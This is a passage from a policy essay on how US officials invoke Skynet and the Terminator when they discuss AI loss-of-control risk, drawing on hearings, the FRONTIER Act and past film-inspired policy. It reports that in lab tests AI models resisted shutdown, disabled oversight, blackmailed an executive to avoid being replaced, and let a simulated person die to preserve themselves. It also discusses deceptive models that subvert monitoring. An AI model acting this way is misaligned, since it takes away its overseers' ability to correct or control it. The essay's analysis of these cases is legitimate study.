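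During that part of the hearing, Shanahan also complained that people in his department did not believe in office automation because they hadn't seen it work. He said he had to convince them it was "real, and not just science fiction". He used Skynet to calm fears about AI, but fought the science-fiction label when it got in the way of adopting AI. The two remarks are consistent, since both rest on his view of what the software could do, but both also suited his job, which was to get the armed forces to use it.

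### Robots with red laser eyes

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that other harms matter more. He is a computer scientist who ran a video game company, and in 2023 he was the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI. In *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, Obernolte (2023) wrote that films, sensational news and people's worst imaginings had portrayed the danger as "evil robots with red laser eyes", or as sentient computers starting a nuclear war. He thought AI was "something completely different", with risks that were "far more abstract, but still equally concerning".

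Obernolte kept using the image of evil robots for at least eighteen months. *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group, describes a dinner where he spoke while leading a House task force on AI. He told the guests that the dangers were substantial but did not include "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes" out of the Terminator. He said he lost sleep over how AI could piece together personal data that was supposed to stay separate, model how people behave, and use those models to influence public opinion. He also worried about disinformation and about AI making malicious people more productive.

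By November 2024 he was describing robots as the public's idea of the danger from AI. He said in WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* that "the average American", if asked about the chief dangers of AI, would describe something from a Terminator film. His task force was looking at disinformation, national security, privacy and cyber fraud.

Obernolte may have been right about which harms deserved attention first. Fraud and privacy violations were already hurting people in 2024, and officials could count the victims, while loss of control had none. But ranking two dangers requires a fair description of both, and he compared a realistic account of the harms he cared about with a caricature of loss of control. Whether software could evade its developer is a question that doesn't depend on robots or laser eyes, and he did not answer it in any of these remarks.

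The omission mattered because of how Obernolte proposed to make law. At the Ripon dinner he said that legislators should first agree on the harms they want to prevent, then design rules to prevent them. Under that approach, a danger that nobody lists at the start gets no rule, even if nobody has argued that it is unreal. The omission would therefore keep warnings about the danger from leading to rules, even though Obernolte was making fun of the films and not the people who give the warnings.

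Obernolte also expected Congress to pass about ten AI bills a year, which would leave plenty of chances to address a danger it had missed. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven bills from a package Obernolte helped write got through committee in July and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. When so few bills advance, prioritizing one danger can mean leaving another unaddressed for years.

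### Loss of control in the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which lists loss of control as a risk. His main partner was Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members joined them. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on the biggest developers.

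Its definition of catastrophic risk has two parts. A model must threaten to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

- help someone to develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
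- evade the control of its developer or a user

The bill separately lists "critical safety incidents", which large developers must have a plan to identify and handle. One is "Loss of control of such model", which counts even if nobody is hurt. Another is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. The bill's definitions do not include loss of control, so a company could dispute whether an agent that ignored one instruction and then stopped had escaped its control. The Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) reports that the government could also order a pause for any model that posed a present or impending catastrophic risk.

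None of this requires a robot or a machine that hates people. But the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out some of what advocates fear. The harm has to come from a single incident, so the definition would miss Christiano's "whimper", in which people lose control over many years. It also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. In the films, Congress funds Skynet and the military lawfully puts it in charge of strategic defence, so losing control of Skynet might not count as a catastrophic risk under the bill, although the manufacturer might still have to treat it as a critical safety incident.

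The bill also treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. This comparison, which was missing from Obernolte's line about robots, requires someone to estimate the danger.

It is less clear that Obernolte himself changed his mind. His latest known use of the line is in his WTOP interview. In the announcement of the bill, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), he spoke of "catastrophic risk" and "serious safety incidents". The columnist, not Obernolte, brought up *WarGames* in the Los Angeles Times column. A politician might drop a joke about robots simply because it would sound odd in a joint announcement with people who take the danger seriously.

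The text of the bill is weak evidence of Obernolte's private views too. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and he told the Los Angeles Times that companies shouldn't face 50 different sets of state requirements. Anyone who wants federal rules to replace state rules on catastrophic risk has to cover much the same ground, whether or not he worries about those risks. Obernolte may also have already thought that software could escape its developers, and objected only to the robots.

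Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft with safety rules for the largest models on 4 June, so the July break-in can't explain where the bill came from. But it gave the sponsors an event to cite, which nobody in Congress had when Obernolte first wrote about laser eyes in 2023. One sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, said in the announcement that an advanced system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a committee hearing in November.

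### David Sacks prefers Orwell

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, also thought a different harm mattered more. On a podcast in November 2025, he said the danger of AI was more like George Orwell's novel *1984* than the Terminator, according to The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*. He described "AI that lies to you, that distorts an answer, that rewrites history" to serve a political agenda.

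Sacks was happy to reason from *1984*, so his objection was to the choice of story, not to fiction as such. The two stories describe opposite problems, since nobody can control Skynet, while the rulers in *1984* have far too much control over everyone else.

The remedies can also conflict. An agency with the power to license AI models or switch them off might prevent a loss of control, but a government could also use it to decide what the models tell people. An official who fears censorship more than loss of control therefore has a reason to oppose such an agency. This argument is better than Obernolte's because it identifies a harm that guarding against loss of control could cause, though it doesn't show which danger is greater.

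Three months earlier, in August, Sacks had discounted the danger of takeover and rejected the "doomer" narrative because several companies were competing to build the most advanced models. He thought this competition would prevent any one model or faction from dominating (Fortune, 2025). He called that kind of domination "Orwellian" too, so he used Orwell to describe both a single all-powerful model and a dishonest chatbot.

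Competition might well prevent one system from dominating, as long as the rival systems stay about equally capable. It would help less if developers lost control of several systems at once, and it also gives every company a reason to hurry.

### Trump's "hoax" and the accord

President Trump came closest to saying that loss of control will never happen. On Saturday 12 September 2026, the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down. Trump responded two days later with six posts on his social network, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. He wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and in a later post he said the hoax included the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities" to get rid of everyone. Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* quotes him calling this idea even wilder than the "Global Warming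 Scam".

His reasons concerned the people giving the warning and the money at stake, not whether people could control a very capable AI system. In a post that appears in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He predicted that AI and data centres would be the greatest engine of economic development in history. He also wrote that the people spreading the fear were working for others who did not have the country's interests in mind.

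The point about industry leaders arguably supports the opposite conclusion, because people who speak against their own financial interest are usually more believable. The point helps Trump's case only if the leaders expect the rules to hurt their rivals more. Sacks and his hosts apparently suspected this, since the podcast's own page, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), accuses certain AI companies of following a "regulatory capture playbook".

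Expert opinion doesn't justify certainty in either direction. Axios collected estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which range from 99.99 percent, given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to Yann LeCun's view that it was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton gave a range of 10 to 20 percent and said that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". Guesses this far apart are poor evidence that the danger is large, but even LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, did not put it at zero.

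House Speaker Mike Johnson softened the claim the next day. He told reporters that "we've all seen this movie before", meaning that the press and social media panic over predicted catastrophes. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him explaining that the president meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years." This is much easier to defend than what Trump wrote, because it denies only that everyone will die within ten years. It would still be true if people lost control of AI in that time without everyone dying.

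Trump does not seem to find robot armies silly in themselves. Just over a week before his posts about the hoax, he shared dozens of AI-generated pictures. Salon's *GIVE THEM NIGHTMARES* (2026) describes one in which he walks through a dark Washington among red-eyed robot soldiers. Those robots are on his side, whereas the idea he called a hoax was that robots might turn on people.

On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

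Trump could call AI takeover a hoax and sign an accord on superintelligence two weeks later without contradicting himself. An auditor can look for cyberattacks and weak security, which he had not called imaginary, and a voluntary accord can relieve the pressure for a binding law. He also gave up very little by signing, so the signature is poor evidence that he had come to believe the warning. He gave up little by posting too, and the posts may have been aimed at the stock market, which was falling that Monday. At the least, the two events show that a president can publicly ridicule the danger and still agree to measures that might reduce it.

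### Whether the films caused any of this

A film might lead an official to dismiss loss of control, or he might dismiss it for other reasons and mention the film as a quick way to say so. The order of events mostly favours the second explanation. Sacks had made an argument based on competition three months before he contrasted the Terminator with Orwell. Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion AI venture, within days of returning to office in January 2025, so he had a large stake in AI's success long before he wrote about marching robots. Shanahan knew from his own work what his algorithms could do. Obernolte's case suggests that the films are not enough to keep the subject off an agenda, because they were just as famous in 2024, when he left loss of control off his list, as in 2026, when he put it into a bill.

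A weakness of this evidence is that transcripts and posts show when an official said something, which can be much later than when he came to think it. The first two Terminator films came out decades before any of these remarks, and a film that an official saw in his youth could have shaped his reaction to the whole subject before he gave anyone a reason, possibly without his knowing it.

The films may also have influenced which danger Obernolte thought he was rejecting, without making him doubt anything that researchers actually claim. When he thought of AI escaping control, he seems to have pictured an army of robots, which he could rule out without considering software that deceives its developer. If he had pictured a program copying itself onto another company's computers, he would have found it harder to leave loss of control off his list. This is a guess, but it fits what he said better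 than the idea that he found the subject laughable, since he took the risks of AI seriously throughout and called them "equally concerning".

Private records could settle more than public ones. A staff memo from 2024 might show whether anyone had explained loss of control to Obernolte without mentioning robots, and what he thought of it. Drafts of a speech might show whether the reference to the film was there from the start or a speechwriter added it after the argument was written.

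An official who uses the image only to express an opinion can still spread it. A junior member of Congress who read the president's posts would have learned that he groups anyone who raises loss of control with people who expect robots to march into cities. That could discourage her from raising it, whatever his reasons for posting.

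## Whether films have moved officials to act

People who think the films help can point to cases where a film seems to have changed what a government did. In the best-known examples, two American presidents each watched a film at Camp David and later signed an order on its subject. It is hard to tell whether the films led to the orders, since the presidents might have signed them anyway.

A film deserves credit for a decision if the official saw it, then asked something the government was not already asking, and then made a decision whose content matches the film. A coincidence could meet this standard, and the standard will miss films that influence voters rather than officials. But it is strict enough to separate stronger cases from weaker ones.

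### Reagan and *WarGames*

Ronald Reagan's case comes closest to meeting the standard. *WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and he watched it the next night. Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructed what followed from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. The next Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail while some lawmakers suppressed smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

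The lawmakers' smiles are a good example of the giggle factor, but they made no difference, because a general has to answer the president's question however silly it sounds. A junior member of Congress who told the same story there would probably not have got an answer.

Reagan's question was new to the people in the room, but not to specialists. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared computer network. Vessey passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and a friend of Ware's. Latham knew that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and that those countries could one day do the same to the United States. In Kaplan's account, the screening brought Ware's concerns to senior policymakers for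 the first time.

The screenwriters had doubted that a teenager could reach a military computer by telephone, so they went to see Ware. He told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a line open. Reagan was therefore reacting partly to an expert's warning that had reached him through the film.

Reagan signed the classified directive NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), on 17 September 1984, fifteen months after the screening. The CIA's archive holds what seems to be an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), catalogued under 1 September 1983. If that date is right, officials had a draft within three months of the screening, though they could have started it before Reagan saw the film.

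The directive warned that the new machines were "highly susceptible to interception" and that hostile powers were already breaking into them. This matches the part of *WarGames* in which a boy dials into a military computer. But even though this is the strongest case of a film moving officials to act, the directive did not address the film's warning about giving a machine control of weapons, which is much closer to loss of control.

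Other events in those fifteen months could explain the directive. In the summer of 1983, newspapers reported that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. One of them testified that September to a House subcommittee, whose chairman opened the hearing with a clip from *WarGames*. The subcommittee's report of April 1984 stressed the need to revise federal guidance on computer security. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), Congress's auditors at the GAO found Reagan's directive in line with the main thrust of those recommendations. The government might therefore have adopted a similar policy if Reagan had never asked his question. It is harder to say what would have happened without the film, since the subcommittee's chairman was using it too.

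The directive made the NSA responsible for securing government, business and personal computers, although the law barred the agency from spying on Americans. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, sponsored a law that overrode the directive. Reagan had asked a good question after seeing the film, but the film didn't show which agency should do the work.

Later accounts tend to make the story neater. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy, and bases this on Kaplan's book. Modern War Institute's *Fred Kaplan Discusses Cyber Warfare, Secrecy*, a summary of a talk by Kaplan, says Reagan "ordered" his advisers to look into hackers, whereas in Kaplan's article Reagan asked a general a question. These accounts all come from Kaplan, so they don't independently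 confirm what happened at the meeting. The screening is easier to confirm, since The War Zone's *War Games, the Film That Inspired Reagan to Take Cybersecurity Seriously* links its date to the Reagan Library's list of films the Reagans watched.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

In 2023 Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order on AI. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, quoted Reed as saying that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the film, he saw plenty more to worry about. Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the film had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. That claim goes further than Reed's remark, which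 implies that Biden was already worried.

Other evidence supports Reed's version. He was in charge of developing Biden's AI strategy and was already meeting outside critics of the technology in the spring, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings before the drafting began, including one in San Francisco in June where Biden told campaigners to take as long as they needed. They don't say when he saw the film, but it opened in American cinemas on 12 July, and by 21 July the White House had said publicly that it was developing an executive order. Unless Biden saw the film well before its release, it can hardly have started the work on the order.

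The order's content matches the film only loosely. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the government and told the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Three months later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) also listed privacy, equity, workers and competition among the order's aims. The order's definition of the most powerful models does resemble the plot, because it included models that might evade human control through deception. But researchers had been warning about this for years, so the definition is not evidence that the drafters got the idea from the film.

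Fake images and voices seem to have influenced Biden's order more than the film did. Biden saw AI-generated pictures of himself and his dog, and he heard software that could imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien report that the possibility of such fakes led him to make labelling a priority, and the order covered it. Real demonstrations can be as vivid as a film and are harder to dismiss as fiction.

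Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Testifying at a House hearing that June, the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer called it "very fear-based", according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. Thierer, who didn't mention Tom Cruise, also complained that the order did things Congress should have been doing.

### The asteroid films of 1998

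skluug offers a different kind of example, in which films build support among the public. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who said on a podcast that people saw a comet hit Jupiter, and that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* then "made quite a splash in the public consciousness". Ord said that this coincided with bipartisan support for work on asteroids that might hit the Earth.

Officials were asking about asteroids well before either film came out. Congress told NASA in 1990 to study how to find dangerous asteroids, and in 1992 a NASA working group proposed a search called the Spaceguard Survey. The comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter in July 1994 and left dark marks as wide as the Earth. That same month, a House committee asked NASA for a plan to catalogue the large asteroids within ten years.

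*Deep Impact* opened on 8 May 1998 and *Armageddon* on 1 July. NASA told Congress in May that it aimed to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, and in July it announced an office to coordinate the search. NASA could not have planned the search in the few weeks after *Deep Impact* opened. Astronomers had also caused a scare that March by announcing that an asteroid might pass very close to the Earth in 2028, a claim they corrected a day later.

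The films may still have made it easier for politicians to fund the search, even if no official learned anything from them. But Ord doesn't name anyone who changed their mind, and "coincided" is a suitably cautious word.

An older story influenced the programme much more clearly. The working group took the name Spaceguard from *Rendezvous with Rama*, a 1973 novel by Arthur C. Clarke in which governments build a warning system after an asteroid devastates northern Italy. The scientists evidently didn't think a name from science fiction would ruin their chances with Congress. But they could justify the search with evidence from craters and orbits, so they didn't need the novel to support their case.

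Ord was not optimistic about repeating this success with other catastrophic risks. One difficulty with AI is that the fiction came first. The public watched a comet hit a planet four years before the asteroid films of 1998, so the films reminded people of something real. *The Terminator* came out more than forty years before the Hugging Face break-in, and for most of that time an official who thought of Skynet had no comparable real event to connect it with.

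### Officials who use the Terminator as a warning

Some officials mention the films to dismiss loss of control, but others have used them to explain their worries. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", his term for the problem of a machine that can kill and whose reasoning people can't know. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made decisions faster, even bad ones. Sir Andrew Pulford, then head of the Royal Air Force, said that a "Terminator 2-type world" was "undoubtedly coming", according to ICDS's *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018).

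Reynolds (2023), who discusses Selva and Work in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thinks this kind of talk is risky. An official who imagines a rival with Terminators may decide to build them first. In the films, the danger comes from a weapon that its own side can't control, but Work was describing an enemy's weapons. If the image did move the Pentagon to act, it could have led the Pentagon to develop autonomous weapons faster. People who want officials to slow down therefore can't assume that it helps them when a film moves officials to act.

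Reynolds also worries that the image distracts from less dramatic uses of AI, such as software that helps the military choose targets. Neither Selva's remark nor Work's shows that the films caused a decision, and Reynolds treats them mainly as a way of explaining the stakes.

Marjorie Taylor Greene's remark about Skynet in June 2025 was more closely tied to a vote. The House had passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for it, but on 3 June she wrote that she hadn't known about that provision and would have voted no if she had.

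FOX 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) quotes Marjorie Taylor Greene saying that taking people's land "to link the future Skynet is not very Republican." She was objecting to eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use. She used "Skynet" to mean the computer networks she feared would need the land, and wasn't arguing about a system that people can't switch off.

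She gave other reasons, and didn't mention Skynet, when she explained her vote at the House hearing on 5 June. She said that the ban violated states' rights and would leave Georgia unable to protect manufacturing jobs in her district. She also asked the five witnesses whether they could predict what AI would be like in one, five or ten years. None of them said yes, and one answered "Not a chance." The difficulty of predicting AI is a fair argument against a ten-year ban, and it doesn't depend on films. She finished by calling herself "pro humanity" and not "pro transhumanity".

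The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. Greene's opposition may well have contributed. Caldwell (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Hotly Debated on Hill*, reported that senators had been paying more attention to the provision since she spoke out. The Hill's *Greene says she'll vote no on 'big, beautiful bill'* noted that the Speaker could lose few votes from his own party. But her threat to vote no would have mattered just as much if she had not used the word "Skynet". PolitiFact reported that hundreds of state leaders had also criticised the ban.

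Greene gave the credit to Senator Marsha Blackburn, according to WMAL's *Rep. Greene*. After the vote she wrote that "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now", as quoted in The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). The film gave her a memorable way to describe a position she also defended on other grounds, but there is no sign that it changed the result.

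At the same hearing, Representative Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, gave a much clearer warning about loss of control without naming a film. He described tests in which AI models had ignored shutdown commands and disabled developers' means of overseeing them. He also cited a model made by Anthropic that had tried to blackmail the people it believed were about to shut it down. Perry asked how Congress could encourage the use of such systems in nuclear security, and wanted to know that they worked properly "before we hand this thing the nuclear codes". He then asked to enter into the record a report by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

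This is close to the plot of *Terminator 2*, but Perry's evidence came from laboratories. He admitted that he might sound like a Luddite, which suggests that he expected some resistance. One witness told him that it was "a real concern", and a few minutes later another, the security expert Bruce Schneier, returned to Perry's point about keeping control. The transcript doesn't show how people in the room reacted, but none of the witnesses who answered Perry treated the subject as fiction. Test results therefore gave at least one official a reason to raise loss of control, without any apparent help from the films.

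### Fiction that governments ask for

Military organisations sometimes commission stories to help them plan. ICDS, an Estonian defence think tank, says that researchers who study warfare were long "squeamish" about their love of science fiction because they feared looking unserious, but that referring to it had become more acceptable by 2018. Its main example is *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel about a war between the United States and China by the defence analyst Peter W. Singer and the writer August Cole. They based its weapons on technology already in development. Singer and Cole later wrote short scenarios for military clients, and call this kind of work "useful fiction".

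In 2020, France's defence ministry set up the Red Team, a group of novelists, screenwriters and illustrators, to imagine threats that French forces might face between 2030 and 2060. One story was about a nation of pirates, and another about a society whose members each live in their own version of reality. Military officers and scientists worked with the writers. The ministry published some of the scenarios and kept others secret.

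These projects easily meet the first part of the standard, since the officials who pay for them read the results. They are also meant to raise questions that planners have missed. It is much harder to tell whether any decision followed, partly because of the secrecy. A planner who changes a budget after reading ten reports and one story may not know which of them persuaded him.

Commissioned stories probably attract less ridicule than a film reference does, although this is an impression that researchers haven't measured. Reagan interrupted a meeting about something else to retell *WarGames*, whereas an officer who discusses a Red Team scenario is doing what the ministry asked and doesn't have to justify bringing it up. The writers of a researched scenario can also explain where each detail came from. ICDS similarly says that *Ghost Fleet* educates readers about current weapons research as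 well as entertaining them. But commissioning a story doesn't make it more likely to come true, and even a well-researched war can be improbable.

*AI 2027* is a scenario of this kind about loss of control, although no government commissioned it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes, roughly month by month, how AI companies automate their own research while the United States and China race each other. In one of its two endings, the AI kills everyone. Some experts were unimpressed, including Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who told the *New York Times* that the forecast did not seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. This is a serious criticism, but unlike a joke about killer robots, it gives the authors a reason to present their evidence.

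Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had recently interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about it, asked Vance whether the United States could pause AI development if the technology became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue its own development during an American pause.

Vance's case meets only the first part of the standard. Douthat was the one who asked about a pause, and Vance is not known to have made any decision because of his reading. Vance's answer also resembles Work's worry about enemies with Terminators. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had described a race with China as a cause of the disaster, and Vance treated the same race as a reason stopping might be hard.

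## How speakers answer the Skynet question

Sooner or later, somebody asks a person who warns about loss of control whether this is just Skynet. The speaker can do one of four things:

- refuse the comparison and say that the real danger is different
- acknowledge it briefly and turn to evidence
- accept it and correct the details that don't apply
- replace it with another comparison or a documented event

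Campaigners against autonomous weapons mostly acknowledged the films and moved on to drones, sentry guns and the law. People who warn about loss of control have tried all four replies.

### Is it honest to refuse?

Piper and Harris both rejected the comparison to Skynet. This is a quick way to tell listeners to stop picturing androids, and it puts the speaker on the same side as anyone who finds *The Terminator* ridiculous.

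skluug thinks it is dishonest. He suspects that speakers know people find the film silly, don't want the danger to sound silly, and therefore say that the two are different. He doesn't accuse anyone of deliberate deception. His complaint is that they choose what to say for its effect on the audience and not because it is true. He also expects it to backfire. If a speaker says that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines overpowering humanity, her listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood her or she is hiding something. Harris came close to doing this. He said that armies of malicious robots were "not the actual concern", and in the next sentence he conceded that some possible path led to them.

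Whether a speaker can honestly reject the comparison with Skynet depends on what they believe. Someone who expects Christiano's "whimper", a gradual loss of human control, can truthfully say that the films are nothing like it, but this would be untrue for someone who expects a single system to seize power quickly, as Yudkowsky does.

Denying one detail of the Skynet comparison is safer than denying the whole comparison. García Martínez found that some British parliamentarians assumed a system must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. She suggests correcting this assumption before making the main point. Doing so removes a misleading part of the Skynet story without claiming that the rest is irrelevant.

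### Accepting the film, with its mistakes

Skluug says he would have told Yglesias that the danger is real and named Skynet, setting aside only the time travel. He thinks a speaker whose claim sounds crazy should admit that with good humour and then stick to the claim. The case for accepting the Skynet comparison is that it lets the speaker answer the question, start from something the listener knows and make clear how much is at stake.

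The case against skluug's answer is that it leaves the film's false details in place, such as the androids and the winnable war. A speaker could correct those too, but after four or five corrections she would be talking mostly about the film.

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, used a film to make his case without being asked about one. At a meeting on AI held by a House committee on competition with China on 25 June 2025, he played a clip that he said was from *The Matrix*. According to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), he told his colleagues that they had just seen humanity fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control" and that this should be a wake-up call for Congress.

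In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz scornfully pointed out that the clip wasn't from *The Matrix* and that the "army" consisted of copies of one character, Smith. That army appears in the sequels, where Smith is a program that has escaped the control of other machines, so it is a poor illustration of people losing control. Krishnamoorthi then went straight on to China's push to dominate AGI, which is a worry about who will control a system, although the clip was supposed to illustrate a system that nobody controls.

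The clip doesn't seem to have spoiled the hearing. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* found the members far better informed than they would have been a few months earlier. Mowshowitz quotes another commentator, Peter Wildeford, calling it the most serious discussion of AGI Congress had ever had. Even Mowshowitz conceded that this kind of thinking can point people towards important things. But nobody at the hearing mentioned the film again, and the exchanges that impressed these writers were mostly about experiments and automated research, so there is little reason to think the clip led to them.

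### Jack Clark turns to evidence

At the same hearing, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, described a test of the company's model Claude Opus 4 (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). The model worked as an assistant at a fictional firm, where emails implied that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark wrote that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests, but that the experimental situation was extreme and nobody had yet seen the behaviour in the real world.

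Such evidence helps because an official can ask questions about it. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry that his computer might turn on him and use his banking data. Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do safety research and publish it. This was a poor reason, since publishing a test result tells people about a problem without fixing it. Dunn then asked whether a system could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic had shown that developers could build such a model, and that one of the company's teams would need about a month to check a single outside model for this behavior. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

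Krishnamoorthi was more insistent. He described a simulation in which a model called Alex could save itself from replacement by letting a man named Kyle die, and he asked Clark to confirm that the model had essentially killed Kyle. Clark talked about edge cases that Anthropic needed to study. Krishnamoorthi took that as a yes, and Clark agreed. Clark's qualification was fair, but people who saw the exchange are more likely to remember that he agreed.

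Mowshowitz found Clark frustrating. He thought Clark had said many helpful things, often well, but had "constantly pulled back from the brink" and dwelt on lesser concerns. He also accused Anthropic of hiding how bad the situation was, without saying what the company was hiding. He criticised Clark for leaving out, among other things, a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would automate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, though that forecast was already public.

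Clark had reasons to be careful. He represented a company that sells AI, and most of the committee wanted to hear how to beat China. One member, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, asked how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest and mentioned Clark's colleagues who had worked in the Biden administration. Mowshowitz recognised that Clark was in a difficult position but still thought he had chosen badly. The exchange with Dunn supports Mowshowitz's view, because Dunn was still uneasy after Clark's reassurance and Clark hadn't told him what to do about it.

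Clark did better when Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that will soon carry out their own research. Clark said you wouldn't want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries to blackmail you. He was using the experiment to explain a danger. Citing evidence works best when the speaker says what danger it points to, because on its own the blackmail test is only an alarming story about a fictional office.

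### Mark Beall and the two races

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who spoke for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, didn't mention a film either. He instead told the committee that the United States was in two races with China, the familiar one for economic and military advantage and another towards superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time". He cited Nobel laureates who feared a catastrophe, and asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

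His written testimony, which the U.S. House of Representatives published, is starker than his spoken remarks. He warns in it of an "existential crisis", recalls the Cuban missile crisis, and says that nobody can win the race to superintelligence, only survive it. When he spoke, he left out the missile crisis and the word "existential", and he suggested a narrow dialogue with China without repeating that a treaty might be necessary. But he added that people might lose control of such systems, which he never quite says in the written version. He may have been saving time, and he may also have judged that a specific danger would sound less extravagant to his listeners than a crisis for the whole species.

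The word "race" also caused a misunderstanding, because some members took the danger to be a human rival. Beall had left killer machines out of his description of superintelligence and had said that a crisis might follow if any nation built it. Representative Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, but he summarised Beall as saying that losing the race could trigger a global crisis. "We have got to win," he concluded. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, brought up the Manhattan Project and predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for everyone else.

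Jill Tokuda of Hawaii understood him better. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether any country, including the United States, could accidentally create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her question came closest to the loss-of-control argument, but her time had run out, so she asked for written answers and no witness responded aloud.

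### Zoos, trains and frogs

Max Tegmark used a much shorter comparison at Senator Sanders's panel in the Capitol on 29 April 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) quotes him telling people to go to the Washington zoo and see who is in the cages. "Is it the smartest species around or not?" he asked.

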